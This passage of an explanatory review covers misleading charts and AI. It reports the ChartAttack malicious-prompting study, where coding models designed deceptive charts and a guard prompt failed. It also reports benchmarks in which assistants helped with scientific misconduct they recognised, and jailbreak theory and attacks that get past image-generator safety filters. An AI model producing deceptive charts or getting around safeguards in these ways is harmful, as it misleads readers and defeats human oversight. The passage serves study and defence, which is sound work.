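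In a small follow-up experiment, combining two misleaders, a 3D effect and marks drawn out of proportion, lowered accuracy by 30.1 points, no more than the 3D effect alone. The deception rate was 14.8% for the combination, compared with 11.1% and 13.0% for its parts. These percentages fit a test of just 63 charts, in which the combination produced the intended answer 8 times and its parts 6 and 7 times. The differences are far too small to show that combinations deceive better.

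Language models make the attack more convenient. Somebody who can't write plotting code can ask for a chart in ordinary language and get many variants with little effort. But the comparison with random choice suggests that the harm comes mainly from well-known design tricks. Anyone with a spreadsheet program can already use these, which limits how much a refusal would achieve.

### The human study

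Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also tested the charts on 48 people recruited online, split equally into a control group and an experimental group. Half of each group had a bachelor's degree, and the rest had finished their education at high school. Everyone first answered 25 questions about correct charts. They then answered 30 questions, for which the control group saw correct charts again and the experimental group saw charts designed by ChartAttack. In this between-subjects design, the control group never saw a misleading chart, so exposure to the tricks couldn't make them suspicious of the correct charts.

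| | Control group | Experimental group |
|---|---:|---:|
| First phase (correct charts for both groups) | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| Second phase (misleading charts for the experimental group) | 88.3% | 71.9% |

The experimental group scored 16.4 percentage points lower in the second phase, which is about five fewer correct answers out of 30. It had done slightly better in the first phase, so weaker chart reading can't explain the result.

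The reported odds ratio was 0.266 (95% confidence interval 0.197 to 0.357), which means that misleading charts cut the odds of a correct answer by about 73%, not the number of correct answers. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the second phase, they were about 7.5 to 1 in the control group (88.3 ÷ 11.7) and 2.6 to 1 in the experimental group (71.9 ÷ 28.1), which gives an odds ratio of roughly 0.34. The published figure is lower because the statistical model also accounts for first-phase accuracy, education, chart type and misleader.

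Education made no clear difference. The authors also give an odds ratio for each misleader, and dual axes, logarithmic scales and unsuitable line charts look the most harmful. However, the statistical model has one term for seeing misleading charts and separate terms for the misleaders, and it doesn't let the effect of a misleading chart vary by misleader. The ratios may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions were, even with correct charts. Most misleaders also appeared in only one to three of the 30 charts, and the authors warn against treating these results as definitive.

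The study shows convincingly that the charts made people less accurate, but it didn't measure the deception rate, which is how often people gave the answer the attacker intended. Most of the models' new errors were not the intended ones, and the same could be true of people.

The conditions also differed from everyday reading. The instructions recommended about a minute per chart and stated that a language model had generated the charts, which may have made participants more careful than someone scrolling through a news feed. But everyday readers don't always need the exact detail that a test question requires. The charts appeared without an article, headline or caption. In Driessen and colleagues' study of a fictional bird population, the accompanying story affected opinions far more than a truncated axis did, so a misleading chart could have quite a different effect in a real article.

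### Two attempted defences

The authors first tried to stop the designers with a guard prompt, which is an instruction in the system prompt (the text an operator writes to set a model's general behaviour before the user's request). The instruction warned the model about misleading designs, prohibited such designs and told the model to treat any misleading examples as attacks.

The guard prompt made no measurable difference. The success rate was 0.988 for line charts, 0.901 for vertical bars and 0.727 for horizontal bars, both with and without the guard. An attempt counted as successful if it produced a valid distortion, whether or not anyone would have fallen for it.

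Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues suggest that the misleading examples in the prompt outweighed a single warning. That could explain the results for bar charts, but the prompts for line charts had no examples. For those, they argue that presenting the task as chart generation hid its harmful purpose. This is less persuasive, because they openly asked for misleading techniques in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that these coding models follow the user's instructions and have learned little about refusing. All three pairs of results also match to three decimal places, which is odd because changing a system prompt usually changes at least a few outputs. The measure may be too coarse to detect such changes.

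Even a successful guard prompt would only help in a hosted product, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete it.

The other defence was meant to protect the reader. Training a small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on AttackViz raised its accuracy on the PlotQA part of the test set from 41.7% to 52.2%. The model improved on all 11 misleaders, by 11.7 to 48.8 points.

The improvement didn't carry over to other datasets. For truncated axes, accuracy rose by 43.1 points on PlotQA, barely changed on ChartQA and fell by 22.2 points on ChartX. The model also got worse at reading ordinary charts, losing 10.9 points on PlotQA, 11.7 on ChartQA and 23.9 on ChartX. It had probably learned to recognize PlotQA's misleading charts rather than to check axes in general.

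Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading charts are. On PlotQA, the training gains 43.1 points on charts with a truncated axis and loses 10.9 on ordinary charts. In a mix of only these two types, it helps overall only if more than about 20% of the charts are truncated (10.9 ÷ (43.1 + 10.9) ≈ 0.20). For 3D charts, where the gain is 14.2 points, the share would have to exceed 43%. Few people's reading contains that high a share of misleading charts.

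### Is ChartAttack a jailbreak?

ChartAttack borrows jailbreak techniques but doesn't require proof that they overcame a refusal. Its success rates don't separate refusals from failed attempts, so when DeepSeek-Coder produced no valid distortion, it may have refused or written a faulty specification.

The paper's own term, "malicious prompting", is therefore the better description. The line chart prompt was especially close to a direct request, since it stated its purpose and contained no examples.

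The leading assistants in this study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only read charts. The results show that misleading charts can fool them, but not whether they would design one, because the researchers didn't ask them to.

### What leading assistants do with similar requests

The closest evidence on assistants comes from requests for help with scientific misconduct, which often involve presenting results in a misleading way. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models from six companies on 270 research scenarios. Each scenario had four versions that asked for improper help, ranging from open to subtle wording, and one that asked for legitimate help. In one scenario, a researcher wants noisy late measurements adjusted so that a growth curve looks clearly positive. This is similar to asking for a misleading chart, although it changes the analysis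 and not just the design.

On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most openly worded requests and 28.3% of the most subtly worded. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of subtle wording, because many of the most open requests asked whether something was acceptable, while the most subtle ones asked the model to do it. The gap is still large between the most subtle version and a more open one that also asked the model to do the work, which the models refused 55.5% of the time. Newer models generally refused more often than older ones from the same company.

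*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested whether eight of these models recognise misconduct when they comply with it. When asked whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, the models answered yes for 91% of the most subtly worded requests. When asked in a separate conversation to do the work, they refused only about a third. The 91% somewhat overstates how well they recognise misconduct, because they also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests. Even so, most of their compliance can't be due to an inability to recognise misconduct.

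Compliance varied widely between models. Of all the improper requests that each model had identified as misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. An average across AI assistants is therefore a poor guide to how any particular product will respond.

Refusal rates were about 7 points lower for requests whose output could be factually correct but misleading because of what it left out. A chart with correct data and a misleading design is similar, since a model that checks each number for accuracy will find nothing wrong. The requests were for text, and the finding is only an association between request type and refusal, but it suggests that models may also be less likely to refuse requests for misleading charts.

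Warnings in the system prompt worked much better in Meguimtsop and Acuna's tests than in ChartAttack. One warning told the model to assess each request for misconduct before answering, and it raised the average refusal rate for improper requests from 58% to 87%. The other listed principles of responsible research and raised the rate to 86%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to only 6% with the first warning and 4% with the second.

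The results probably differ from ChartAttack's mainly because of the models and prompts. Most of the models in the misconduct study were general assistants with some training in refusal, and they weren't shown a series of examples of the forbidden behaviour. Some still improved much less than others. With the instruction to assess requests first, refusals of the most subtle requests rose from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Such a warning seems to work best when it can activate a tendency to refuse that the model already has.

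*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* also found large differences between companies, in this case for persuasive text. GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request without a jailbreak. A misleading sales chart is much less obviously harmful than extremist persuasion, so these results don't show that GPT and Claude would refuse to make one.

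A model can also mislead in its conclusion without distorting its numbers. In an experiment from *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents analysed social science data under instructions to look for defensible methods whose results best fitted a given hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent reversed its written verdict. If agents behave similarly with charts, an assistant might draw a chart properly but give it a misleading title. ChartAttack doesn't test for this.

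Many requests that produce misleading charts are innocent, and an assistant usually can't tell why a user wants an axis to start at 48. Instead of refusing, it could draw the chart and point out that the axis exaggerates the difference. But assistants may not do this unprompted. In a preliminary study, *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (2026), agents rated deliberately flawed charts without any hint to look for problems. The results suggest that they may give misleading design too little weight unless asked to check for it.

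Users may even get a poor chart without wanting one. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) tested models on public data from Statistics Netherlands and found that the models rarely followed good charting practice without explicit guidance.

Developers could train models to handle such requests better, but the existing chart-related safety data cover harmful questions about charts, not requests to design misleading ones. *ChartNet* (2026), a large dataset for teaching models to understand charts, includes 7,000 safety training examples that pair harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. A typical question asks whether a chart proves that some racial group causes crime. These examples can teach a model not to draw a hateful conclusion from an accurate chart.

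## Can models recognise or correct a misleading chart?

People increasingly ask AI models to read charts for them, so a misleading chart can deceive someone who barely looks at it. An investor might upload a company's sales graph, ask whether sales are growing and get the wrong answer because the vertical axis is upside down. Multimodal models released between 2023 and 2025 did much worse on misleading charts than on ordinary ones, and some did no better than guessing. Many models make fewer of these errors when they extract a chart's data before answering, but the extraction is often inaccurate.

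A model can answer a question about a chart correctly without recognising that the chart is misleading, in which case it can't warn the user. For example, it can read the right value off a bar chart without noticing that the axis starts at 48. It can also notice an inverted axis and still describe a rise as a fall.

### How misleading charts change a model's answers

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested ten models on 800 pairs of charts and collected more than 16,000 responses. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but one used a misleading design. Each of the eight misleading designs appeared in 100 pairs. The models answered the same question about both charts on a seven-point scale, for example by rating the difference between two bars, and nothing in the prompt hinted at deception.

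Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, distorted aspect ratios changed those of nine, and truncated axes changed those of seven. 3D pie charts affected only three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust of the commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its answers changed significantly on three designs. It identified the inversion in 79% of the charts with an inverted axis, while the open-weight models never did.

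This study counts a model as misled if its answers to the two charts differ, even if neither answer is right. A weak model can therefore look robust by giving the same answer every time. On truncated axes, the test statistic for LLaVA-1.6 and InternLM (z = −1.00) is what one changed answer in 100 would produce. Both seemed to resist the truncation, but they are small, older models and were probably repeating the same answer rather than recognising the truncation.

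A follow-up by Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, deals with this by comparing each answer with the correct one. If G is the correct answer, O the model's answer for the ordinary chart and M its answer for the misleading chart, the Deception Score is the average over all pairs of

|M − G| − |O − G|

Suppose the correct answer is 3, and a model answers 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one. Its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair adds the difference, 2, to the total. A score of 0 means the misleading designs added no error on average.

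The ten models' overall scores ranged from 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL 8B. Qwen3-VL 32B did almost as badly, at 0.62, so a larger model wasn't necessarily safer. Inverted axes caused by far the most error, adding about two to two and a half steps for eight of the models but only 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They account for about half of GPT-4o's overall score of 0.50 and nearly two thirds of Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.42.

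In *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 605 questions from their benchmark of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 misleaders. Like CALVI, the benchmark includes trap answers, which are the wrong answers a misleading chart is meant to produce. Random guessing would get 25.4% of questions right and choose the trap 25.4% of the time. The best model, InternVL2.5 78B, got 48.0% right. GPT-4o got 34.9% right and chose the trap 38.4% of the time, more often than guessing would, so the charts were leading it to the intended mistake. On charts with inverted or otherwise unconventional scales, the models chose the trap 66.9% of the time on average.

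The benchmark has no ordinary versions of its charts, so it can't show how many of the questions the models would have got wrong anyway. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 misleading charts and 124 ordinary ones. Average accuracy on the misleading charts was 26.4%, barely above the 25.6% expected from guessing and about 24 percentage points lower than on the ordinary charts.

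One test in their collection, CHARTOM, shows the same data as both an ordinary and a misleading chart. The models' average accuracy fell from 48% on the ordinary charts to 22% on the misleading ones, while people's accuracy in an earlier study fell from 89% to 49%. People's accuracy fell further, but they still read the misleading charts about as well as the models read the ordinary ones.

The models did better on real misleading charts from the internet, averaging 34.7%, perhaps partly because they could answer some questions from general knowledge. When Tonglet and colleagues gave 22 such questions to GPT-4o, it got 77% right with the charts and 50% without them. General knowledge is little help with charts of very recent data.

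Newer models improved, but the gap remained. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions about misleading charts correctly and 89.5% of those about ordinary charts.

### Answering from a table or a redrawn chart

Tonglet and colleagues tried six ways of correcting these errors without retraining the models. The two that worked both start by having the multimodal model write out the chart's data as a table.

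In the first approach, table-based question answering, a separate language model receives the table and the question but never sees the chart. If the numbers in the table are right, an inverted or truncated axis can't mislead the model, because the axis has no effect on the table.

In the second, the language model uses the table to write plotting code, and ordinary software draws a new chart with default settings. The multimodal model then answers from the new chart, or from the original if the code fails. The code worked least often for scatter plots (79%) and stacked bar charts (80%).

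The table shows the accuracy of the three models in this experiment, all from 2024. Qwen2.5 7B answered from the extracted tables and wrote the plotting code.

| Model | Type of chart | Original chart | Extracted table | Redrawn chart |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Misleading | 22.4% | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Ordinary | 48.4% | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| Ovis1.6 9B | Misleading | 24.5% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
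| Ovis1.6 9B | Ordinary | 56.5% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | Misleading | 23.8% | 44.1% | 25.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | Ordinary | 57.3% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Tonglet and colleagues report that answering from the table raised scores by 15.4 to 19.6 points on misleading charts and lowered them by up to 8.5 points on ordinary ones. These figures differ slightly from those in the table above, apparently because the baseline scores vary within the paper. For Qwen2-VL, answering from the table improves the overall score only if more than about 27% of the charts are misleading (7.3 ÷ (19.6 + 7.3) ≈ 0.27).

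Redrawing significantly helped two of the three models. The paper recommends it where accuracy on ordinary charts matters most, because none of the losses on those charts was statistically significant. But InternVL2.5 lost 4.9 points on ordinary charts with either method, and a test of 124 charts could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Both methods depend on accurate extraction. If the table is wrong, the language model has no image to check it against, and redrawing produces a clean chart of the wrong numbers. The misleading design feature can itself cause the extraction error. When Tonglet and colleagues checked InternVL2.5's tables by hand, 81% were correct for truncated axes, but only 15% for inverted axes, 8% for 3D effects and none for dual axes. A truncated axis only requires the model to match the top of each bar to the scale, whereas dual axes require it to work out which line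 belongs to which scale. In one dual-axis example, it read both lines mainly from the left-hand axis.

Extracting a chart's data into a table is unreliable for inverted axes, the design that did the most damage in Mahbub and colleagues' tests. Even perfect extraction can't correct some misleading charts. For example, if the designer left out inconvenient years, they will be missing from the table too.

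The other four corrections kept the original chart and added information to the prompt, such as the extracted table, the axis labels or a warning that named the chart's misleading feature. None helped significantly, and the warning raised scores by at most 4.9 points.

### Corrections for newer models

Table-based answering lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on ordinary ones. Tonglet and colleagues attribute the drop to the second step, in which the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B answered the question. Their test doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini would have done if it had answered from its own table.

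Mahbub and colleagues (2026) tested a similar correction that kept the original image. The model first described the chart as structured text, including its data, axes and scale ranges, and then answered using both the description and the image. This reduced the Deception Score for eight of the ten models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.42 to 0.23. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.10 to 0.02, which they call a 76% reduction, although the drop is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

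It is surprising that this worked, since adding a table beside the picture hadn't helped in Tonglet and colleagues' experiment. The fuller description and newer models may explain the difference. The description also had an optional "visual warnings" field, which may well have encouraged the models to look for flaws, although Mahbub and colleagues say their prompt gave no explicit hint of deception.

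The correction was far from complete. GPT-4o's score for inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, and Qwen3-VL 32B got worse on truncated axes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model got slightly worse overall. In some of the examples the researchers examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the wrong values. In others, it correctly identified the axis as inverted but still answered from the slope of the line.

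Chen and colleagues tried having the model find the flaw first. The model marked suspicious regions, a script drew boxes around them, and the model then answered questions using both the original chart and the boxed version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34.4% to 42.7%, but the best model, InternVL2.5 78B, gained less than a percentage point. A manual check of failures found that the models had marked the wrong region in more than half of them. Even when the models found the right region, they got about a third of the questions wrong.

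The largest reported gain comes from ChartCynics, a system that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Mirage*. One part examines enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the question, so that the question can't bias what it finds. A second part extracts the text and numbers, and a third resolves conflicts between the first two. The researchers trained the third part on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that penalised answers that fell for the deception. Accuracy on misleading charts rose from 45.6% for Qwen3-VL 8B alone to 74.4% for the full system.

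Zhang and colleagues report that ChartCynics also read ordinary charts better. That would be an important advantage, since they say that typical defences make a model too quick to treat sound charts as misleading.

### Recognising that a chart is misleading

Models that read charts well can still be poor at detecting misleading designs. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in late 2025, in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*. The models beat the average human score on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test. But when given neutral prompts to judge charts from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and corrected versions of those charts, all three did poorly at identifying the misleading elements, although Claude did better than the other two.

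More explicit prompts can produce much better results. *Is this chart lying to me?* introduced Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading. Each model was given definitions of 12 ways a chart can mislead and asked which, if any, were present. GPT-4.1 caught 94.3% of the misleading charts and o3 caught 90.1%, both with an overall accuracy of about 84%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy was only 54.0%, lower than the roughly 70% it would have scored by calling every chart misleading.

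False alarms are the main weakness of the better models. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound charts and o3 about a third. False alarms matter more when misleading charts are rare. If 50 charts in 1,000 were misleading, GPT-4.1 would flag about 47 of them but also about 380 sound charts, so only about one warning in nine would be right. The false alarm rate could be lower for everyday charts, because the sound charts in Misviz came from a Reddit forum for striking visualisations and may be unusually complex.

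The models were also much worse at identifying what was wrong. GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right misleaders for 53.6% of the misleading charts, and o3 for 58.8%. In a sample of 30 of GPT-4.1's errors, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting a dual axis because a chart had two lines, and ten came from misjudging the size of bars or pie slices.

Models can become less accurate at detecting misleading charts when the prompt lists more ways a chart can mislead. Lo and Qu (2024) found this in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, which tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4 with vision), Microsoft Copilot, an early version of Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA-NeXT.

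### Checking the specification instead of the picture

Some misleaders are easy to detect without an AI model if the chart's specification is available. A bar chart's specification records where the axis starts, so a program can flag any value other than zero. If the tick values decrease from bottom to top, the axis is inverted. If evenly spaced ticks are labelled 10, 20, 40 and 45, the intervals are inconsistent. Programs that apply such rules are called linters, after the tools that check code for common mistakes.

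A picture contains only pixels, so a linter first needs another program to work out the axis labels and their positions. The Misviz paper measured how much this matters with a linter that covered six of its 12 misleaders. On synthetic charts with known axis data, the linter was right 99.7% of the time when it flagged a chart, and it caught 52.2% of all the misleading charts. It did almost as well on these charts when a model trained on similar ones extracted the axis data from the pictures.

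The extraction worked poorly on real charts. The linter caught only 20.4% of the misleading charts, and only 63.1% of its warnings were right. About 70% of the charts were misleading, so flagging charts at random would have been right more often.

Linters also apply only the rules that somebody has programmed. Draco, for example, expresses design knowledge as formal constraints that a solver checks. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026), extending Draco is slow because experts must write and debug each new rule by hand. A strict rule can also flag legitimate designs, such as an inverted axis for ocean depth.

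Linters are therefore of little use to someone who finds a chart on social media, but they could work well inside an assistant that makes charts. Such an assistant usually writes a specification or code first, so the company running it could check for a truncated or inverted axis before the user sees the chart. This would catch many of the designs in *ChartAttack*, even when the model had not refused the request.

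### Repairing a misleading chart

Das and Mueller (2025) built *MisVisFix*, a tool that finds flaws in a picture of a chart, explains them and draws a corrected version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracts the data. Claude and GPT-4.5 then each look for flaws, using a list of the 74 flaws in Lo and colleagues' taxonomy, and write code for a new chart. If the code fails, the tool sends the error message back to the model for another try. The tool may also change the chart type, for example by replacing a crowded pie chart with sorted bars.

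In a test on 360 misleading charts and 90 sound ones, the tool MisVisFix found 98% of the flaws, and 94% of the flaws it reported were real. The 96% in the paper's claim that it "correctly identifies 96% of visualization issues" is an F1 score, which combines those two figures. The same models without the tool's structured prompts had an F1 score of 0.69. VizLinter, which checks and repairs charts written in the Vega-Lite specification language, scored 0.61. Das and Mueller could compare VizLinter on only about 35% of the charts, and they had to recreate the specifications by hand.

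MisVisFix's much higher scores can't be compared with those on Misviz, because MisVisFix gets credit for each flaw it finds, including easy ones such as a missing title. The misleading charts in its test also came from Lo and colleagues' published collection, so some of them, along with discussions of their flaws, may have been in the models' training data.

GPT-4.5's code for new charts succeeded 94.3% of the time and Claude's 88.7%. But code can run without errors and still plot the wrong values, and users have little reason to suspect them when the redrawn chart looks neat. MisVisFix lets users upload the original data when extraction fails, which avoids this problem for those who have the data and realise something is wrong.

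## Why do safeguards that work on text fail on images?

Developers first trained models to refuse harmful requests in text, and those refusals carry over only partly to image generators. Many of these generators can't refuse in words, so companies rely on filters, most of which screen for nudity and gore. A fake photograph of an arrest or a forged receipt usually contains neither. It does harm because somebody presents it as real, and a filter can't detect that from the image.

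### Two ways safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work on language models. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third.

Some of this conflict comes from the training method itself. Wei and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4. In simplified form, its training with human feedback maximises

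R − βD + γL

where R is the score for giving answers that people prefer, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. Refusing a harmful request raises R. But it also increases D if the earlier version would almost never have refused at that point in the text. A bigger model faces the same trade-off.

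The second explanation is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its abilities from an enormous, varied dataset, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that the safety examples never covered, and carry it out. To test this, Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests into a text encoding that looks like gibberish to people. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read them, and it complied with 34%, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English.

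Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". They also doubt that developers can prevent jailbreaks by fixing one attack at a time. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse them, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of the other attacks worked.

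The models in these tests are long out of date, and the explanations were hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' training. Their best evidence comes from control prompts, which kept the form of an attack but changed the wording that was supposed to create the conflict. These prompts almost always failed. Researchers still use the second explanation. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training fails on unfamiliar attacks because the training data is limited.

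### When the request is a drawing task

A request for a picture can create the same mismatch. Suppose a model has learned to refuse to write threatening letters and has separately learned to draw posters and letters. If nearly all of its refusal examples were text conversations, it may still draw a threatening letter. Refusal examples that include images are also scarce. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that unsafe training data with images is much harder to collect than text.

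Competing objectives probably contribute too. Companies want image generators to help with film props, satire and illustrations for fiction, all of which involve drawing things that never happened. Training that rewards this help can make a model less likely to refuse a request for a fabricated record.

The most direct measurement of the gap between text and images is a pilot experiment in *Typo*, by Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026). They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection for testing language models, asking once for a text response and once for an image containing the text. Compliance averaged 43.8 percentage points higher for images and was higher in all eight categories of harm.

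Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap across 400 requests, but the experiment has other limits. Xie and colleagues made each request only once in each format, so the result doesn't show what a user could get by asking repeatedly. AdvBench covers harm in general and wasn't designed to test deception. The images were pictures of text, not fake photographs. They classified each response only as a refusal or as compliance, so even a useless result could count as compliance.

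The last limit may matter most, because the two versions were not quite equivalent. The image version asked for a picture displaying the wording of the harmful request, so a model could comply by copying out a request for dangerous instructions without supplying the instructions themselves. In the main experiments, where a judge scored how severe and usable the harmful content was, direct requests succeeded much less often. On AdvBench, the success rates for four other commercial image generators ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to 29% for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite. The 43.8-point gap therefore shows that one model's refusals depended heavily on the output format, but it doesn't show that image generators produce that much more harmful content.

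A larger benchmark, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), points in the same direction. It tested unified models, which both interpret and generate images. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 6.2% of text requests and 26.4% of requests for an image. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 36.4% and 44.0%. The text and image requests described different scenarios, which weakens the comparison. Google's results also came from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images.

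Training a language model to generate images may even weaken its refusals of harmful text requests. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, compared the language model Qwen2.5-7B with two unified models built on it. When asked for harmful text, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 25.7% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for Bagel.

Peng and colleagues also looked at how the models began their answers to 630 of these requests. The original model gave a combined probability of 94.2% to first tokens that typically lead to a safe response. Tar-7B gave them 17.3%, and Bagel less than 0.002%. Image generation itself may not be the cause, because further training of any kind can erode refusals if it leaves out safety examples. This comparison can't separate the two effects.

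### What each stage of an image product can see

Companies don't publish the full designs of their image products. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) outlines a typical design. Filters check the request's keywords and meaning before the image is generated, and another filter checks the image afterwards. Products with a chat interface add a language model that talks to the user and often rewrites the request. The order varies, and one model may do several of these jobs.

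| Stage | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The conversation, uploaded files and any purpose the user mentions | Whether the stated purpose is true, and what the picture will look like |
| Prompt filter | The wording of the request and, in some products, uploaded images | Details that later stages will add |
| Prompt rewriting | The request and sometimes the results of a web search | Any purpose the user keeps quiet about |
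| Image generator | The rewritten prompt and any reference images | Usually, why the user wants the picture |
| Output filter | The finished picture and, if the product passes it on, the prompt | Whether the scene happened, whether the people shown agreed to it, and where the picture will appear |

Suppose a customer whose parcel arrived intact wants a refund anyway, and asks a chat model for a phone photograph of a crushed box on a doorstep. The model has a reason to refuse only if the customer mentions the refund. A crushed box doesn't trigger the prompt filter. The rewriting stage may then make the photograph more convincing by adding realistic dents and evening light. It may also drop any mention of the refund, because the generator needs only a description of the scene. The output filter then receives a picture of a damaged parcel, much like those that honest customers take.

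Splitting the work between stages creates further gaps. If the filter checks the prompt before it is rewritten, it never checks the details that rewriting adds. These details can be substantial in products that research a short prompt before generating the image, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0.

A filter that checks inputs separately can also miss harm that comes from combining them. An ordinary portrait and an ordinary photograph of a police station can become a false picture of an arrest. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of text-only requests, 34.8% of requests that combined two pictures, and 31.3% of requests spread over four turns of generating and editing.

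The chat model has the most context and may have had the most training in refusal, but it doesn't necessarily use either. Lee and colleagues separated refusals that a model wrote itself from blocks imposed by the surrounding system. GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals itself for text requests, but for image requests, every refusal by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 was a block imposed by the system's filters.

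Open models often lack those filters. Peng and colleagues gave open unified models 390 requests for unsafe images, and none of the models refused any of them. They attribute this to designs that keep image generation separate from the part of the model that could decline. Only about 15% to 22% of the images counted as harmful in light of the request, but some of the rest may have been harmless because the models drew badly. Peng and colleagues suggest that Bagel may have scored well on privacy because it couldn't draw a recognisable likeness of a particular person. Such protection would disappear as the generator improved.

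### What output filters were built to find

The filter released with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in 2022 shows how a simple output filter works. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the code. It used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, placing a picture close to phrases that describe it. The filter compared each finished picture with 17 forbidden concepts and blacked it out if

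cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ for any i from 1 to 17

where v is the list of numbers for the picture, cᵢ is the list for a concept, and τᵢ is the limit for that concept. The cosine is higher when the two lists are more alike.

The developers had published the filter's concepts as numbers, not words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP until the numbers matched. All 17 concepts were sexual. Three more, all describing children, made the filter stricter when a picture resembled them. The filter did not cover violence, and Stable Diffusion placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people.

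The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but blocked none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden.

Research on attacking such filters grew quickly, as the related work in Mustafa and colleagues' paper shows. Rando and colleagues had tested Stable Diffusion's filter by hand. SneakyPrompt, one of the first automated attacks, used reinforcement learning to search for prompts that a filter would let through. Later systems used language models to rewrite prompts or several AI agents to refine them. By late 2024, these methods filled much of a survey by Liu and colleagues. The target images changed much less. SneakyPrompt targeted sexual images, and Mustafa and colleagues' 2026 comparison of attacks still used prompts about nudity and violence. These studies show that people can get past image filters, but they provide little evidence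 about filters for deception, which most of them never tested.

Filters have also worked best on the content that developers worried about first. In the *Adversarial Nibbler* project (2024), volunteers looked for prompts that produced unsafe images. Image classifiers caught 99.5% of the sexual images they submitted, 58.8% of the violent ones and 32.5% of those labelled "other". Developers of newer products seem to have similar priorities, at least when filtering input images. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how pictures make people feel, the filters of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly blocked explicit sexual content and extreme gore.

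### Why deception isn't visible in the pixels

Output filters are suited to detecting nudity and gore because both are visible in the image itself. Some cases are borderline, such as medical photographs, but a wound looks the same whatever the user plans to do with the image.

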